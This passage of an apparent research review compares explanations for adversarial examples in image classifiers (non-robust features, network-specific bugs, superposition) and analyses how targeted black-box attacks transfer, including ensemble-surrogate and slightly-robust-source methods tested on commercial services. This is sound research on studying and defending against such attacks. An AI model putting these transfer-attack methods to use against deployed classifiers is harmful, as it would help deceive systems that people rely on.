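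Robust features may also have leaked, because all these labels were random. The CIFAR-10 limit was twice the one Ilyas and colleagues used, which leaves more room for leakage. Four of the STL-10 accuracies, from 18.6% to 25.4%, are roughly at or below the level Ilyas and colleagues reached in their control experiment with a robust network. The comparison is rough because the datasets and limits differ, but those four results are weak evidence for non-robust features. Most of the CIFAR-10 accuracies are at least 50%, which is harder to explain by leakage. A fixed rule for choosing labels would have reduced the problem, for example by making the first network's chosen class the next one on the list and the second network's the one after that.

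### Do ordinary different mistakes arise this way?

Waseda and colleagues built these images to contain patterns from two wrong classes. An ordinary attack uses only the source model, so it does not optimize the image for the class that the target model will predict. In a targeted attack, each step raises the source model's score for the chosen class and lowers its scores for the other classes, especially those to which it assigns a high probability. If the source model predicts "dog" and the target model predicts "frog", the frog patterns must either have entered the image as a by-product of the attack or have been there before it.

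The second possibility deserves more attention than the paper gives it. The ImageNet results of Ozbulak and colleagues suggest that an attack may only weaken the evidence for "cat", so that the target model predicts its own runner-up class. The networks would still weigh the contents of the image differently, but the patterns that decide their predictions could be ordinary visible ones.

Ordinary different mistakes would be harder to test directly. A researcher could label each example with the target model's wrong class and train a new network on them, but there would be few examples. In the targeted PGD attack on ResNet-18 described earlier, only 250 of 5,000 images caused VGG-16 to make a different mistake. At that rate, the whole CIFAR-10 training set would supply about 2,500 examples. The researcher would also have to separate the effect of the perturbation from the effect of classes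 that look alike. The N-targeted attack avoids both difficulties, but it tests artificial mistakes instead of ordinary ones.

Some independent evidence suggests that networks of different architectures weigh features differently. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang and colleagues compared which regions of an image different classifiers were sensitive to under attack. The similarity was close to zero between standard classifiers, and between standard and adversarially trained ones. It was consistently positive only among adversarially trained classifiers. If adversarial training discourages the use of non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, the remaining features would be more alike across networks. However, the comparison measures where a network is sensitive, not which wrong class it favours.

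The evidence is thinner for nearly identical networks, whose disagreements are harder to explain. Waseda and colleagues conclude from their retraining results that networks with the same architecture and initial weights learn non-robust features differently. The results also fit another explanation. Suppose two such networks weigh dog and frog patterns in almost the same way. An attack could add both kinds of pattern to an image until "dog" and "frog" were nearly tied in both networks, then break the tie in opposite directions with a small extra change that exploited a quirk of each. New networks could still learn real classes from either set of labels, as they did in the experiment, even though the disagreement came from the quirks.

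To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to measure how strongly each network responds to the patterns that moved the other. For example, they could train several new networks on images relabelled with the first network's chosen class, then use these networks to compute new perturbations that add only the patterns they learned. If the first original network responded to these perturbations much more strongly than the second, the two would differ in how heavily they weigh those patterns. Similar responses would point to quirks.

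Waseda and colleagues leave open whether some of the different mistakes have a cause other than non-robust features. They also suggest that targeted attacks, which are harder to carry out, may rely more on features specific to the source model. This would fit their results for aircraft, where targeted attacks led networks to make the same mistake less often than non-targeted attacks did.

### Does the new network merely copy the old one?

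The relabelling test rests on the assumption that a network trained on mislabelled images can do well on real ones only if the mislabelled images contain patterns that help classify real ones. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) suggested instead that the wrong labels carry information about the trained network that produced them, so a new network trained on them partly copies that network. This would be an indirect form of distillation, in which one network is trained to imitate another.

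Wallace showed that such learning does not need perturbations. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching a test accuracy of 63.1%. He then kept the 18,768 training images that it misclassified, labelled them with its wrong answers and trained a new ResNet-18 on them. The new network had never seen a correctly labelled image, but it reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits assigned digits to pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled 8. A new network trained only on the clothing with these labels then recognised 91% of real handwritten digits.

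Engstrom and colleagues reply that the relabelling experiment also works when the new network has a different architecture, so the new network cannot be copying the old one's weights. It must be learning the features the old network used, as their theory predicts. For example, a half-trained network may associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse in a green field "frog". A new network trained on that error also learns to associate green with frogs, which helps it recognise real frogs. If the old network's errors came from patterns with no value for real images, a new network trained on them would do badly on real images. They add that Preetum Nakkiran built a set of adversarial examples whose labels matched the attacked network's answers, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful.

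The reply is convincing but limited. Both sides accept that information passes from the old network to the new one, and differ mainly over what to call it. In Wallace's CIFAR-10 experiment, the visible content of an image was related to its wrong label, because the half-trained network had assigned the label based on the unaltered image. But when a researcher assigns labels at random, only the perturbation connects the image to its label. Wallace's results therefore do not offer another explanation for the accuracy in the random-label experiments.

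A smaller example of Wallace's comes closer to showing one network copy another without useful features. He assigned random labels to 32 random points in a plane, trained a network to reproduce all the labels, and trained a second network on adversarial examples made from the first. The second network gave the original label for 23 of the 32 points. No real pattern connected the points to their labels, so the second network must have recovered part of the first network's boundary. But the first network had trained on these same points, so the example does not show that copying a boundary's accidental features would help a network classify new data, which is what the relabelling experiments measure.

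The retraining results of Waseda and colleagues meet the condition the reply depends on, because VGG-16 learned from images made with two ResNet-18s almost as well as ResNet-18 did, or better. The medical experiments by Mouton and colleagues do not meet it, because the attacked and new networks had the same architecture. These experiments extend the finding to new kinds of image but add little to the dispute about copying.

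### Features that work for only one kind of training

Even if the patterns are useful, they may be useful only to a certain kind of network. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a real feature should help under different ways of training, which they call paradigms. Besides supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled images, they tested three methods that learn from images without labels:

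- contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognise two altered versions of the same image
- masked image modelling, in which a network fills in hidden parts of an image
- diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images

Li and colleagues used another procedure from Ilyas and colleagues to build training sets that contained either robust or non-robust features of a supervised network. They trained a network on each set under each paradigm, fitted a simple linear classifier to its internal activity and measured accuracy on real images. To make the paradigms comparable, they divided each accuracy by the one the same paradigm reached with the original images. For CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four scores was 0.791 with robust features and 0.307 with non-robust ones. The non-robust features worked well only in supervised learning. Li and colleagues conclude that these features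 are more like shortcuts that suit one paradigm than like real features of the images.

Adversarial examples followed the same divide. They transferred well between supervised networks of three different architectures, but poorly between paradigms, even when the networks had the same architecture. However, part of this divide depended on how Li and colleagues set up the attack. Their default attack on the contrastive objective reduced classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but a simplified version reduced it to 33.2%.

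The low scores may also have a simpler cause. Each image in the non-robust training sets looks like one randomly chosen picture and contains only faint patterns of the class on its label. A method that ignores labels will mostly learn the visible picture, which is unrelated to the label, so the linear classifier gets few features that help predict the label. The low scores would then reflect what these methods learn when a stronger pattern is present, and the faint patterns could still be predictive in real images.

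The objection weakens this explanation of different mistakes less than the paper's title suggests. Waseda and colleagues compared only supervised networks, and no one disputes that the patterns are useful for those. Li and colleagues' findings even support part of the explanation, since they show that the way a network learns affects which non-robust features it uses. They do not show whether changing only the random order of the training images has a similar but smaller effect.

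Later studies have not settled whether non-robust features should count as features. Mouton and colleagues trained only supervised networks, so their results do not directly address Li and colleagues' argument. But when they degraded the medical test images with blur, noise, contrast changes and similar corruptions, the accuracy of networks that had learned only non-robust features mostly fell to slightly above chance. On one dataset, ordinary training gave 27.7% accuracy on the degraded images and adversarial training gave 60.9%. Non-robust features are therefore predictive in images like those used for training, but much less so when the images change.

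Two other studies examine superposition, a possible cause inside the network. A network often represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the representations overlap, and a perturbation aimed at one concept interferes with others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports evidence from toy models and ResNet-18 that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found that superposition alone was enough to make small synthetic models vulnerable. It also found that models trained on similar data developed similar patterns of interference, which would explain why an adversarial example made for one model can fool another.

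This account could extend to different mistakes. Two networks might learn the same features and give them the same weights, but pack them together differently. A perturbation that spilled over from "cat" into "dog" in one network could then spill over into "frog" in the other. The "frog" response would come from how the second network packs its features, so the image would not need to contain any pattern that predicts "frog" in real photographs.

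## The second explanation: weaknesses peculiar to one trained network

A perturbation may also fool a network by exploiting a blind spot in that particular network's weights, left by an accident of its training. Crawford and colleagues call the result an adversarial bug. The perturbation doesn't add or remove any pattern that helps to classify real images, including patterns of the wrong class.

If an adversarial example exploits a bug, meaning a weakness peculiar to one trained network, it should fool that network but not another with the same architecture and training data but a different random seed. A new network trained on such examples, each labelled with the wrong class, should learn nothing about real images. Examples built from non-robust features should fool both of the original networks, and a new network trained on them with wrong labels should learn something about real images.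 Ilyas and colleagues expect adversarial examples to transfer wherever two networks use similar features in a similar way.

### Examples that fool one network only

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built examples that pass both tests for bugs. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18, f, on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack, and ten more ResNet-18s, f₁ to f₁₀, from other random initial weights. The attack was a version of targeted PGD that looks for the altered image x′ that minimises

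L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

The first term falls as f gives a higher probability to the chosen class t, and the second falls as the other ten networks give a higher probability to the correct class y. The search therefore favours changes that affect f alone.

Nakkiran tested the examples on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had not been used in the search. A separate experiment repeated the fixed-label version of the relabelling test.

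| Attack and limit | Attacked network gives chosen class | Fresh network gives chosen class | Accuracy on real images after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| With extra term, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| PGD, ℓ2, 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| With extra term, ℓ2, 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The two rows for ordinary PGD also give rough same-mistake ratios of 52% and 83% for networks that differ only in their seed. Nakkiran does not report how many of the remaining examples led to a different wrong class.

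The retrained networks scored below the 10% expected from guessing because they had learned the visible content of the images. Each training picture was labeled as the class after the one it showed, so on real images the networks predicted the class after the correct one 75.9% and 70.8% of the time.

The extra term could have distorted this result, because it rewards changes that strengthen the original class, and those might have hidden faint patterns of the chosen class. Crawford and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with random labels, so that the visible picture did not predict the label. A new network still reached only 11.3% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for ordinary PGD examples. With fixed labels, the figures were 7.8% and 33.4%. The perturbations therefore contained almost nothing useful about the chosen class.

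Waseda and colleagues suggest that differences in how networks use non-robust features can largely explain examples like Nakkiran's. The retraining results are evidence against this. If f had relied on a useful pattern that the other networks ignored, the perturbations would have contained that pattern, and a new network could have learned it.

Engstrom and colleagues, replying for the original paper, accept that bugs exist. They claim that removing every bug would not make networks robust, because ordinary attacks also exploit useful features. They add that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between features and transfer, since a new network learned nothing from the examples that failed to transfer. The two sides therefore agree on the main facts, but neither measured how often an ordinary attack produces a bug.

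### How a bug can arise

Nakkiran also built a dataset in which every weakness must come from training. Each image is all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. With black as −1 and white as +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. It was still robust after one pass through the data, but by the end of training a change of 0.01 per pixel changed its answer on almost every test image. Memorising the wrong labels had apparently bent the decision boundary close to ordinary images.

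The case is artificial, and Engstrom and colleagues note that the weakness disappears without label noise or overfitting. But two networks that memorise the same wrong labels could easily bend their decision boundaries in different places, so an adversarial example that exploits this weakness could fool one network but not the other.

Nakkiran also objects that Ilyas and colleagues define non-robust features too broadly. For any robust feature, one can construct a fragile function that takes the same values on all real images, so every dataset has non-robust features by their definition. Whether a weakness counts as a feature or a bug then depends partly on what networks tend to learn, which is a reason to test for bugs with other networks, as Crawford and colleagues did.

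### How often ordinary attacks find bugs

Crawford and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and compared it with four others that differed only in their random seed. They used targeted PGD with 100 steps and kept the examples that changed the attacked network's answer. For each one, they averaged the class probabilities of the other four networks, written f̃, and measured how much the average changed between the original image x and the altered image x′:

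JS_Δ = JS( f̃(x), f̃(x′) ) / ρ(y, y₁)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and largest when no class has a nonzero probability in both. The divisor ρ(y, y₁) is the average distance between the outputs for a real image of the correct class y and a real image of the wrong class y₁. Dividing by it corrects for how confident the networks usually are. A value near 1 means the perturbation changed the four networks' average output about as much as swapping in a real image of the wrong class would. A value near 0 means the perturbation barely changed that output, which Crawford and colleagues take as the sign of a bug.

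They report the share of examples that fall below each of three cut-offs. Even the loosest, 0.10, is strict. If one of four confident networks switched completely from "cat" to "frog" and the others did not change, the value would be about 0.37. An example below 0.10 therefore did not confidently fool any of the four.

| Training of the networks | ε | Attacked network still correct | JS_Δ below 0.01 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
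|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 51.4% | 64.3% |
| Standard | 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 32.3% | 39.6% |
| Standard | 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 10.4% | 14.5% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 5/255 | 78.8% | 9.0% | 29.8% | 42.8% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 9.0% | 26.1% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 7.5% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 3.5% |

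For the standard network, the share of bugs fell from about two thirds at 1/255 to almost nothing at 8/255. For a ResNet-18 trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it also fell, from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that exploiting a bug often takes a smaller change than altering a feature, but that PGD mostly alters features once the limit allows it. To estimate how large a change is needed to alter a feature, they used only the other networks' gradients to search for the smallest perturbation that fooled the attacked network. On CIFAR-10 this averaged about 3.3/255, which fits the steep fall between 3/255 and 8/255.

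However, the number of bugs rose and then fell as the perturbation grew. The standard network was right on 94.1% of unaltered images, so the attack changed its answer on about 28% of them at 1/255 and 90% at 3/255. Bugs therefore made up roughly 18% of all test images at 1/255, 36% at 3/255, 14% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

The bugs also remain as ε grows, because every perturbation allowed at 1/255 is still allowed at 8/255. Nakkiran's attack, which has a different goal from ordinary PGD, found an example that fooled only one network for nearly every image at 8/255, while ordinary PGD almost never did. The decline therefore reflects which examples ordinary PGD finds at larger sizes.

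At the smallest perturbation sizes, the measure may also count some feature-based examples as bugs. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 8 in the other networks' scores, and a perturbation containing dog patterns cuts that lead to 5. The probability of "cat" falls only from 99.97% to 99.3%, and JS_Δ is about 0.05. If the attacked network started with a lead of 2, the same drop of 3 would fool it. The example would then count as a bug under the 0.10 cut-off, even though all five networks responded equally to the dog patterns. The true share of bugs at 1/255 could therefore be well below 64%.

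### Adversarially trained networks

Crawford and colleagues describe adversarially trained networks as strikingly resilient to bugs. On CIFAR-10, this resilience comes from how few attacks succeeded. The adversarially trained network was right on 87.8% of unaltered images, so the attack changed only about 9% of its answers at 5/255. Bugs accounted for about 4% of all test images, compared with 14% for the standard network. Among successful attacks alone, however, bugs made up a larger share for the adversarially trained network (42.8%) than for the standard one (14.5%).

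At 8/255 the order reverses, and the adversarially trained network has bugs on about 10% of images, compared with 0.2% for the standard one. This is probably because the standard network's features are already easy to alter at that size. For the adversarially trained network, the smallest feature-based perturbation averaged about 13/255, four times the standard network's average. Bugs remain a sizeable share of successful attacks until the limit is well above 13/255. On SVHN, their share for adversarially trained networks fell from 14.2% at 5/255 to 1.3% at 32/255.

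### Are bugs a separate weakness?

If a bug depends on an exact arrangement of pixel changes, a slight shift of the image should undo it. Crawford and colleagues tested this with the random changes they had used in training: flips, crops, rotations of up to two degrees and small changes of colour. They applied these to two sets of examples at ε = 16/255, one from ordinary targeted PGD and one from Nakkiran's method. The attacked network still gave the attack's target class for 95.1% of the ordinary examples. For Nakkiran's non-transferring examples, it gave the target class 3.9% of the time and returned to the original class 85.7% of the time.

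The test compares ordinary examples with bugs that the researchers built on purpose, at a size where ordinary PGD rarely produces any, so it does not show that the examples with low JS_Δ at 1/255 or 3/255 are equally fragile. There is some evidence that they may be. On CIFAR-10, Waseda and colleagues tried attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the source model, and these failed even on that model's own version from 20 passes earlier. But such examples lie close to the decision boundary, which would also explain the failure, whatever pattern the perturbation contained.

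Better evidence comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It cut the share of examples below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8% at 1/255, and from 39.6% to 16.2% at 3/255. The average size of the smallest feature-based perturbation did not change. The method therefore reduced one weakness but not the other, which suggests that they have different causes.

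### Which explanation fits which outcome

Adversarial bugs are the most direct explanation for why an adversarial example fails to fool a target model. A perturbation that exploits an accident in the source model's weights should have little effect on any other network. Non-robust features can also explain this failure, but only if the target model gives the altered patterns little weight or the perturbation is too small to reach the target's decision boundary.

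Bugs peculiar to one network are a poor explanation for why two networks make the same mistake. Two networks with unrelated bugs would rarely misclassify the same image, and when they did, they would give the same wrong answer only by chance or because both ranked the same class second. The agreement is easy to explain if the image contains a pattern that both networks associate with "dog".

A pure bug cannot cause a different mistake, because a different mistake requires a perturbation that also moves the target model across a boundary, which a pure bug by definition does not do. If bugs alone caused different mistakes, the different-mistake ratio should also have fallen towards zero as perturbations grew, since bugs nearly vanished among ordinary PGD examples as the perturbation limit rose from 1/255 to 8/255. Waseda and colleagues instead found that the ratio stayed about constant or rose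 with ε. The two studies used different norms and architectures, so their ranges match only roughly, but the limit in the main CIFAR-10 experiments of Waseda and colleagues, ε = 1.0, is more than twice 0.38, the average ℓ2 size at which Crawford and colleagues could fool a network through features.

An attack might also combine the two, weakening the evidence for "cat" in both networks while exploiting a bug that raises the score for "dog" in the source model only. The source model would then output "dog", and the target model would output its own runner-up, perhaps "frog". Crawford and colleagues' measure would not reveal the bug, because JS_Δ rises whenever the other networks' outputs change, whatever the reason. A near-zero share of bugs at 8/255 therefore means that few perturbations rely on bugs alone, but bugs may still influence which wrong class the source model outputs.

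The measure doesn't show how often the networks make different mistakes either. If the attacked network predicts "dog" and the other four all predict "frog", JS_Δ is close to 1, much as it would be if all five predicted "dog". The average also hides any disagreement among the four. Crawford and colleagues could count the different mistakes with their existing networks by recording each one's predicted class for every example.

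### Do twins use the same features?

Crawford and colleagues assume that networks trained from different seeds rely on the same features, so they treat anything that affects only one of them as a bug. They base this on earlier findings that such networks, especially convolutional ones, have very similar decision boundaries, and they concede that the assumption may fail where performance varies a lot between training runs. But Waseda and colleagues conclude from their N-targeted experiments that the random order of the training images is enough to make networks learn non-robust features differently. If so, some of the supposed bugs could be useful patterns that only the attacked network relies on. Waseda and colleagues suggest that targeted attacks, the kind Crawford and colleagues used, may be especially likely to exploit such patterns.

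The two positions are closer than they seem. Twins could learn nearly the same features but weigh them slightly differently. The assumption would then be accurate enough to sort most examples into bugs and features, but the twins would still assign some images to different wrong classes because of the small differences in weighting.

Retraining could show how often the assumption fails. Crawford and colleagues retrained on ordinary PGD examples and on examples built with Nakkiran's method. They could also retrain on only the ordinary examples with JS_Δ below 0.10. If training images behave like test images, an attack at 3/255 would yield about 18,000 such examples from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. If these examples are bugs, a new network trained on them with their wrong labels should learn almost nothing. If it did well on real images, many of the examples would contain useful patterns,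 either because only the attacked network relied on those patterns or because the perturbation was too small to show in the other networks' outputs.

### When features overlap inside the network

Superposition, the overlap of features inside a network, may cause weaknesses that one network has and a similar network lacks. A network represents each feature as a direction in its internal activity, and two features interfere when their directions are not at right angles. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, distinguish superposition from the more familiar fact that a single neuron often responds to several features. That can happen even when the directions are at right angles, if they are not lined up with the neurons.

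Whether two networks share a weakness therefore depends on the angles between their features and not on which neurons represent them. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* proves for a simple linear model that two networks with the same angles have the same best attack directions, even if one network's internal space is a rotated copy of the other's. It also gives a formula for the side effects of an attack. If wⱼ is the direction from which the network reads class j, pushing the internal activity from class j towards class k changes the score of any class l in proportion to

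wₗ · (wₖ − wⱼ)

The formula shows how overlap could cause a different mistake. Suppose two networks have a two-dimensional internal space in which "cat" is (1, 0) and "dog" is (0, 1). Network A has "frog" at (0.71, 0.71), and network B has it at (−0.71, 0.71). A push from "cat" towards "dog", in the direction (−1, 1), raises the "dog" score by 1 in both networks. It leaves the "frog" score unchanged in A but raises it by 1.41 in B. With a large enough push, A answers "dog" and B answers "frog", and both answers stay the same for any larger push.

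The paper's experiments show that the seed alone can decide whether an attack transfers. Small networks had to pick which of seven classes had the most evidence in the input, after compressing that evidence into two dimensions. When the evidence for each class was independent of the others, networks from different seeds arranged the classes at different angles, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When certain pairs of classes tended to appear together, 33% did. When all seven classes formed a ring in which neighbours often appeared together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. The experiment recorded whether the second network was fooled but not which class it gave, so the low rates mean that the second network was rarely fooled, and the results don't show how often two fooled networks made different mistakes.

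In image classifiers, the arrangements are more alike. The researchers trained networks from five seeds on each of four datasets and correlated the networks' patterns of overlap between classes. The correlations ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 and were lowest for CIFAR-10 networks whose last internal layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, where little overlap was necessary. Similar but not identical arrangements would fit the finding that twin networks mostly make the same mistake but sometimes make different ones. However, the study did not test whether attacks transferred between these image classifiers, so the link is a conjecture.

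In one of its side experiments, the researchers took a network pretrained on millions of photographs and trained it further on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was near 100%, and the order of the classes varied at random between runs. They suggest that networks trained only on CIFAR-10 arrange the classes similarly because they have trouble telling the same pairs apart, and that a nearly perfect network has no such trouble to influence its arrangement. If so, highly accurate networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model could make different mistakes more often than weaker networks trained from scratch, though nobody appears to have tested this.

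*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* provides some evidence from a larger network, an ImageNet ResNet-18, but does not compare networks trained with different seeds. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity down into estimated features. In the last stage of the network, PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many of these features as ordinary images did, as expected if the attack works by combining many small interferences. The paper also proposes that networks can learn from relabelled adversarial examples because the perturbations combine features that are useful in themselves.

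Superposition could therefore underlie both explanations. If two networks pack their features in the same way, an attack on one should transfer to the other and look as if it exploits a shared non-robust feature, whereas if they pack them differently, it should look like a bug. To test whether overlap also causes different mistakes, one could take a pair of twins, apply the formula to the target model's own weights, and check whether it predicts the wrong class that the target model gives.

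## What disagreement means for black-box attacks

Whatever makes two networks choose different wrong classes, the effect on an attack depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who only needs a photo-sorting program to misclassify a picture of a cat succeeds with any wrong answer, such as "dog" or "frog". If the attacker needs the program to answer "dog", the attack fails whether it answers "frog" or "cat".

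A targeted attacker can check beforehand that the source model predicts the chosen class, but the target model may still predict a different one. In the targeted PGD attack on ResNet-18 described earlier, about 15% of the examples that fooled ResNet-18 also fooled VGG-16, but only about 9% made VGG-16 predict the same wrong class.

### Chosen classes in 2016

Liu and colleagues measured how often a chosen class transferred between their five ImageNet networks. For each of 100 photographs, they hand-picked a wrong class unrelated to the picture, then altered the photograph until the source network predicted that class. This worked on the source every time, but the other four networks predicted the chosen class on only 0% to 4% of the images, averaging 1.6%. Non-targeted examples with about the same distortion fooled the other networks on 61% to 95% of images.

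A rate of 1.6% is well above the 0.1% expected if errors were spread evenly over the 999 wrong classes, so the push towards the chosen class did transfer slightly. Allowing more distortion did not improve the rate. One-step attacks did worse, usually failing to make even the source network predict the chosen class, whatever the perturbation size.

Liu and colleagues then attacked four networks at once and tested the images on the fifth. If pᵢ(t) is the probability that network i gives to the chosen class t, the attack minimises

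−log( Σᵢ αᵢ · pᵢ(t) )

where the weights αᵢ are equal and add up to one. The fifth network now predicted the chosen class on 38% of images when it was ResNet-152, 43% for ResNet-101, 46% for ResNet-50, 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet. The distortion was about a third larger than before, but extra distortion had not helped attacks on a single network. Nor can one unusually good source explain the improvement, since none had exceeded 4% alone.

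The four source networks did not always predict the chosen class themselves, with rates ranging from 63% to 99%. Liu and colleagues point out that the formula favors a high average probability for that class but doesn't require any particular network to predict it. If three networks give the chosen class a probability of 100% and the fourth gives it 0%, the average is still 75% and the loss is only 0.29.

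A two-dimensional map around one photograph suggests why the held-out network sometimes predicted the attack's chosen class and sometimes did not. The regions where the four source networks predicted that class lined up well. ResNet-101, which the attack had not used, predicted it in a much smaller region with nearly the same centre.

Liu and colleagues also submitted targeted examples to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data they did not know. Of 100 examples made on VGG-16 alone, 57 received labels unrelated to the picture and 2 received labels close to the target class. Of 100 made on four networks, 76 received unrelated labels and 18 received labels close to the target class. If the close matches are among the unrelated labels, other errors rose only from 55 to 58 but fell from 96% to 76% of all errors. The researchers judged the labels by eye, so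 these numbers are rough.

### Why several sources help

A perturbation that has to work on several networks gains little from a quirk of one of them. As a simplified example, suppose each network's gradient towards "dog" has length one and is the sum of two parts, one shared by all networks trained for the task and one unique to that network. Suppose also that all these parts are at right angles to one another and that the shared part supplies a tenth of the squared length. The gradients of any two networks then have a cosine similarity of 0.1.

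Averaging the gradients of n networks keeps the common part at full strength, but the peculiar parts point in unrelated directions and partly cancel. The cosine between the average and the gradient of a new network is

0.1 / √(0.1 + 0.9/n)

This is 0.10 for one source, 0.18 for four, and at most 0.32 however many the attacker adds. A step of the same length raises the new network's "dog" score about 75% faster with four sources than with one.

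The peculiar part can include adversarial bugs as well as useful patterns that only some networks weigh heavily. Waseda and colleagues therefore predicted that attacking several networks together should make different mistakes less common, because the altered image would mostly contain patterns that all the source networks associate with the chosen class. They tested this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images by adding DenseNet-121 as a second source. The one-source and two-source attacks both used ten steps of targeted PGD at ε = 1.0 and the same chosen class for each image. The table also gives measures calculated from their counts.

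| | ResNet-18 alone | ResNet-18 with DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 not fooled | 414 | 1,988 |
| VGG-16 unfooled | 3,910 | 1,954 |
| Different mistake | 250 | 216 |
| Same mistake | 426 | 842 |
| Different-mistake ratio | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Same-mistake ratio | 9.3% | 28.0% |
| Disagreement share | 37% | 20% |

The number of different mistakes fell from 250 to 216, as predicted, and the disagreement share also fell. But the different-mistake ratio rose, because the number of different mistakes fell by only 14% while the number of images that fooled ResNet-18 fell by 34%. The fall in different mistakes could also be partly luck. If the two counts were independent, they would typically differ by about 22 by chance. The number of same mistakes doubled, which is far too large a change to explain by chance. So the second source clearly made the networks agree more often, but it is much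 less clear that it removed disagreements.

A targeted attacker gains by either measure. The rate at which the two networks made the same mistake tripled among images that fooled ResNet-18, and rose from 8.5% to 16.8% across all 5,000 images. The true gain may be larger, because the counts leave out VGG-16's answers to the 1,988 images that did not fool ResNet-18, some of which may have fooled VGG-16.

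Waseda and colleagues say the attack became weaker against ResNet-18 because it no longer exploited patterns that only ResNet-18 uses. Ten steps may also have been too few to fool two networks. Their 100-step N-targeted attack nearly always succeeded on CIFAR-10 at the same ε, although making two networks predict different chosen classes ought to be harder than making both predict the same one. They also did not attack DenseNet-121 alone, so it could be a better source than ResNet-18 for attacks on VGG-16. The results of Liu and colleagues are better evidence that combining networks matters, because every single source did badly.

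### Sources that disagree with each other

If peculiar weaknesses cancel when sources are combined, an attacker should prefer sources whose weaknesses differ. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, give this idea a theoretical basis. They split the expected loss of an attack into two parts:

loss on target models = loss on source models + transfer gap

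The first part is small if the attack succeeds on the source models and keeps succeeding when the image changes slightly, a property Zheng and colleagues call flatness. The second depends on how much the population of target models differs from that of the source models, counting only differences that affect the attack. They therefore choose source models that vary both across and within architectures, and look for an altered image that is flat for all of them. They report a significant improvement over 23 earlier attacks, for both targeted and non-targeted goals, and find that flatness and diversity each contributed.

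The theory is more useful for choosing source models than for guaranteeing that an attack will succeed. It builds on a standard theorem that limits how far the average over a sample can differ from the average over the whole population. With four source models and 95% confidence, that limit is at least 0.85 on a loss that runs from 0 to 1, so it rules out very little. The limit also applies to the average loss over many possible target models, while an attacker usually faces one.

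When two networks respond to different patterns, a targeted attack computed on one often fails to make the other predict the attacker's chosen class. But an attacker with access to both networks can use their disagreement to find the patterns they share.

### Slightly robust sources

A single source network can also produce targeted attacks that transfer well if its training has already removed some of the weaknesses specific to it. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) compared ResNet-50 networks adversarially trained with different ℓ2 limits. They altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, by up to 16/255 per colour value and chose a different wrong class as the target for each.

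The table gives the percentage of images on which three target models predicted the chosen class. CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with captions. Here it picked the class name that best fitted the picture.

| ℓ2 limit in the source's training | VGG-16 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 40.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

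A limit of 0.1 is so small that, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, it changes each colour value by less than a tenth of one level out of 255. Yet it nearly doubled the rate on VGG-16 and raised the rate on ViT more than eightfold. The table also shows how much attacks had improved since 2016, when no single source exceeded 4%. Much of that improvement came from the loss function. The attack in the table directly raises the logit of the chosen class. With ordinary cross-entropy instead, a standard source reached only 9.6% on VGG-16.

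These rates also limit how often the models can have made different mistakes. If the source always predicted the chosen class, VGG-16 could have predicted a different wrong class for at most 60% of the images from the standard source and at most about 21% of those from the slightly robust source.

Springer and colleagues attribute the gain to overlap between the features of different networks. To measure this overlap, they altered one picture until the source's last internal layer responded to it as it did to a second, unrelated picture. They then checked whether a target network also responded similarly to both pictures. If it did, the two networks must react to many of the same patterns. Over 9,900 pairs, the average cosine similarity between VGG-16's responses to the two pictures was 0.33 for a standard source, 0.53 for a source with a training limit of 0.1, and 0.33 for a limit of 5.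 In ViT, the average rose from 0.07 to about 0.2 before falling to 0.09.

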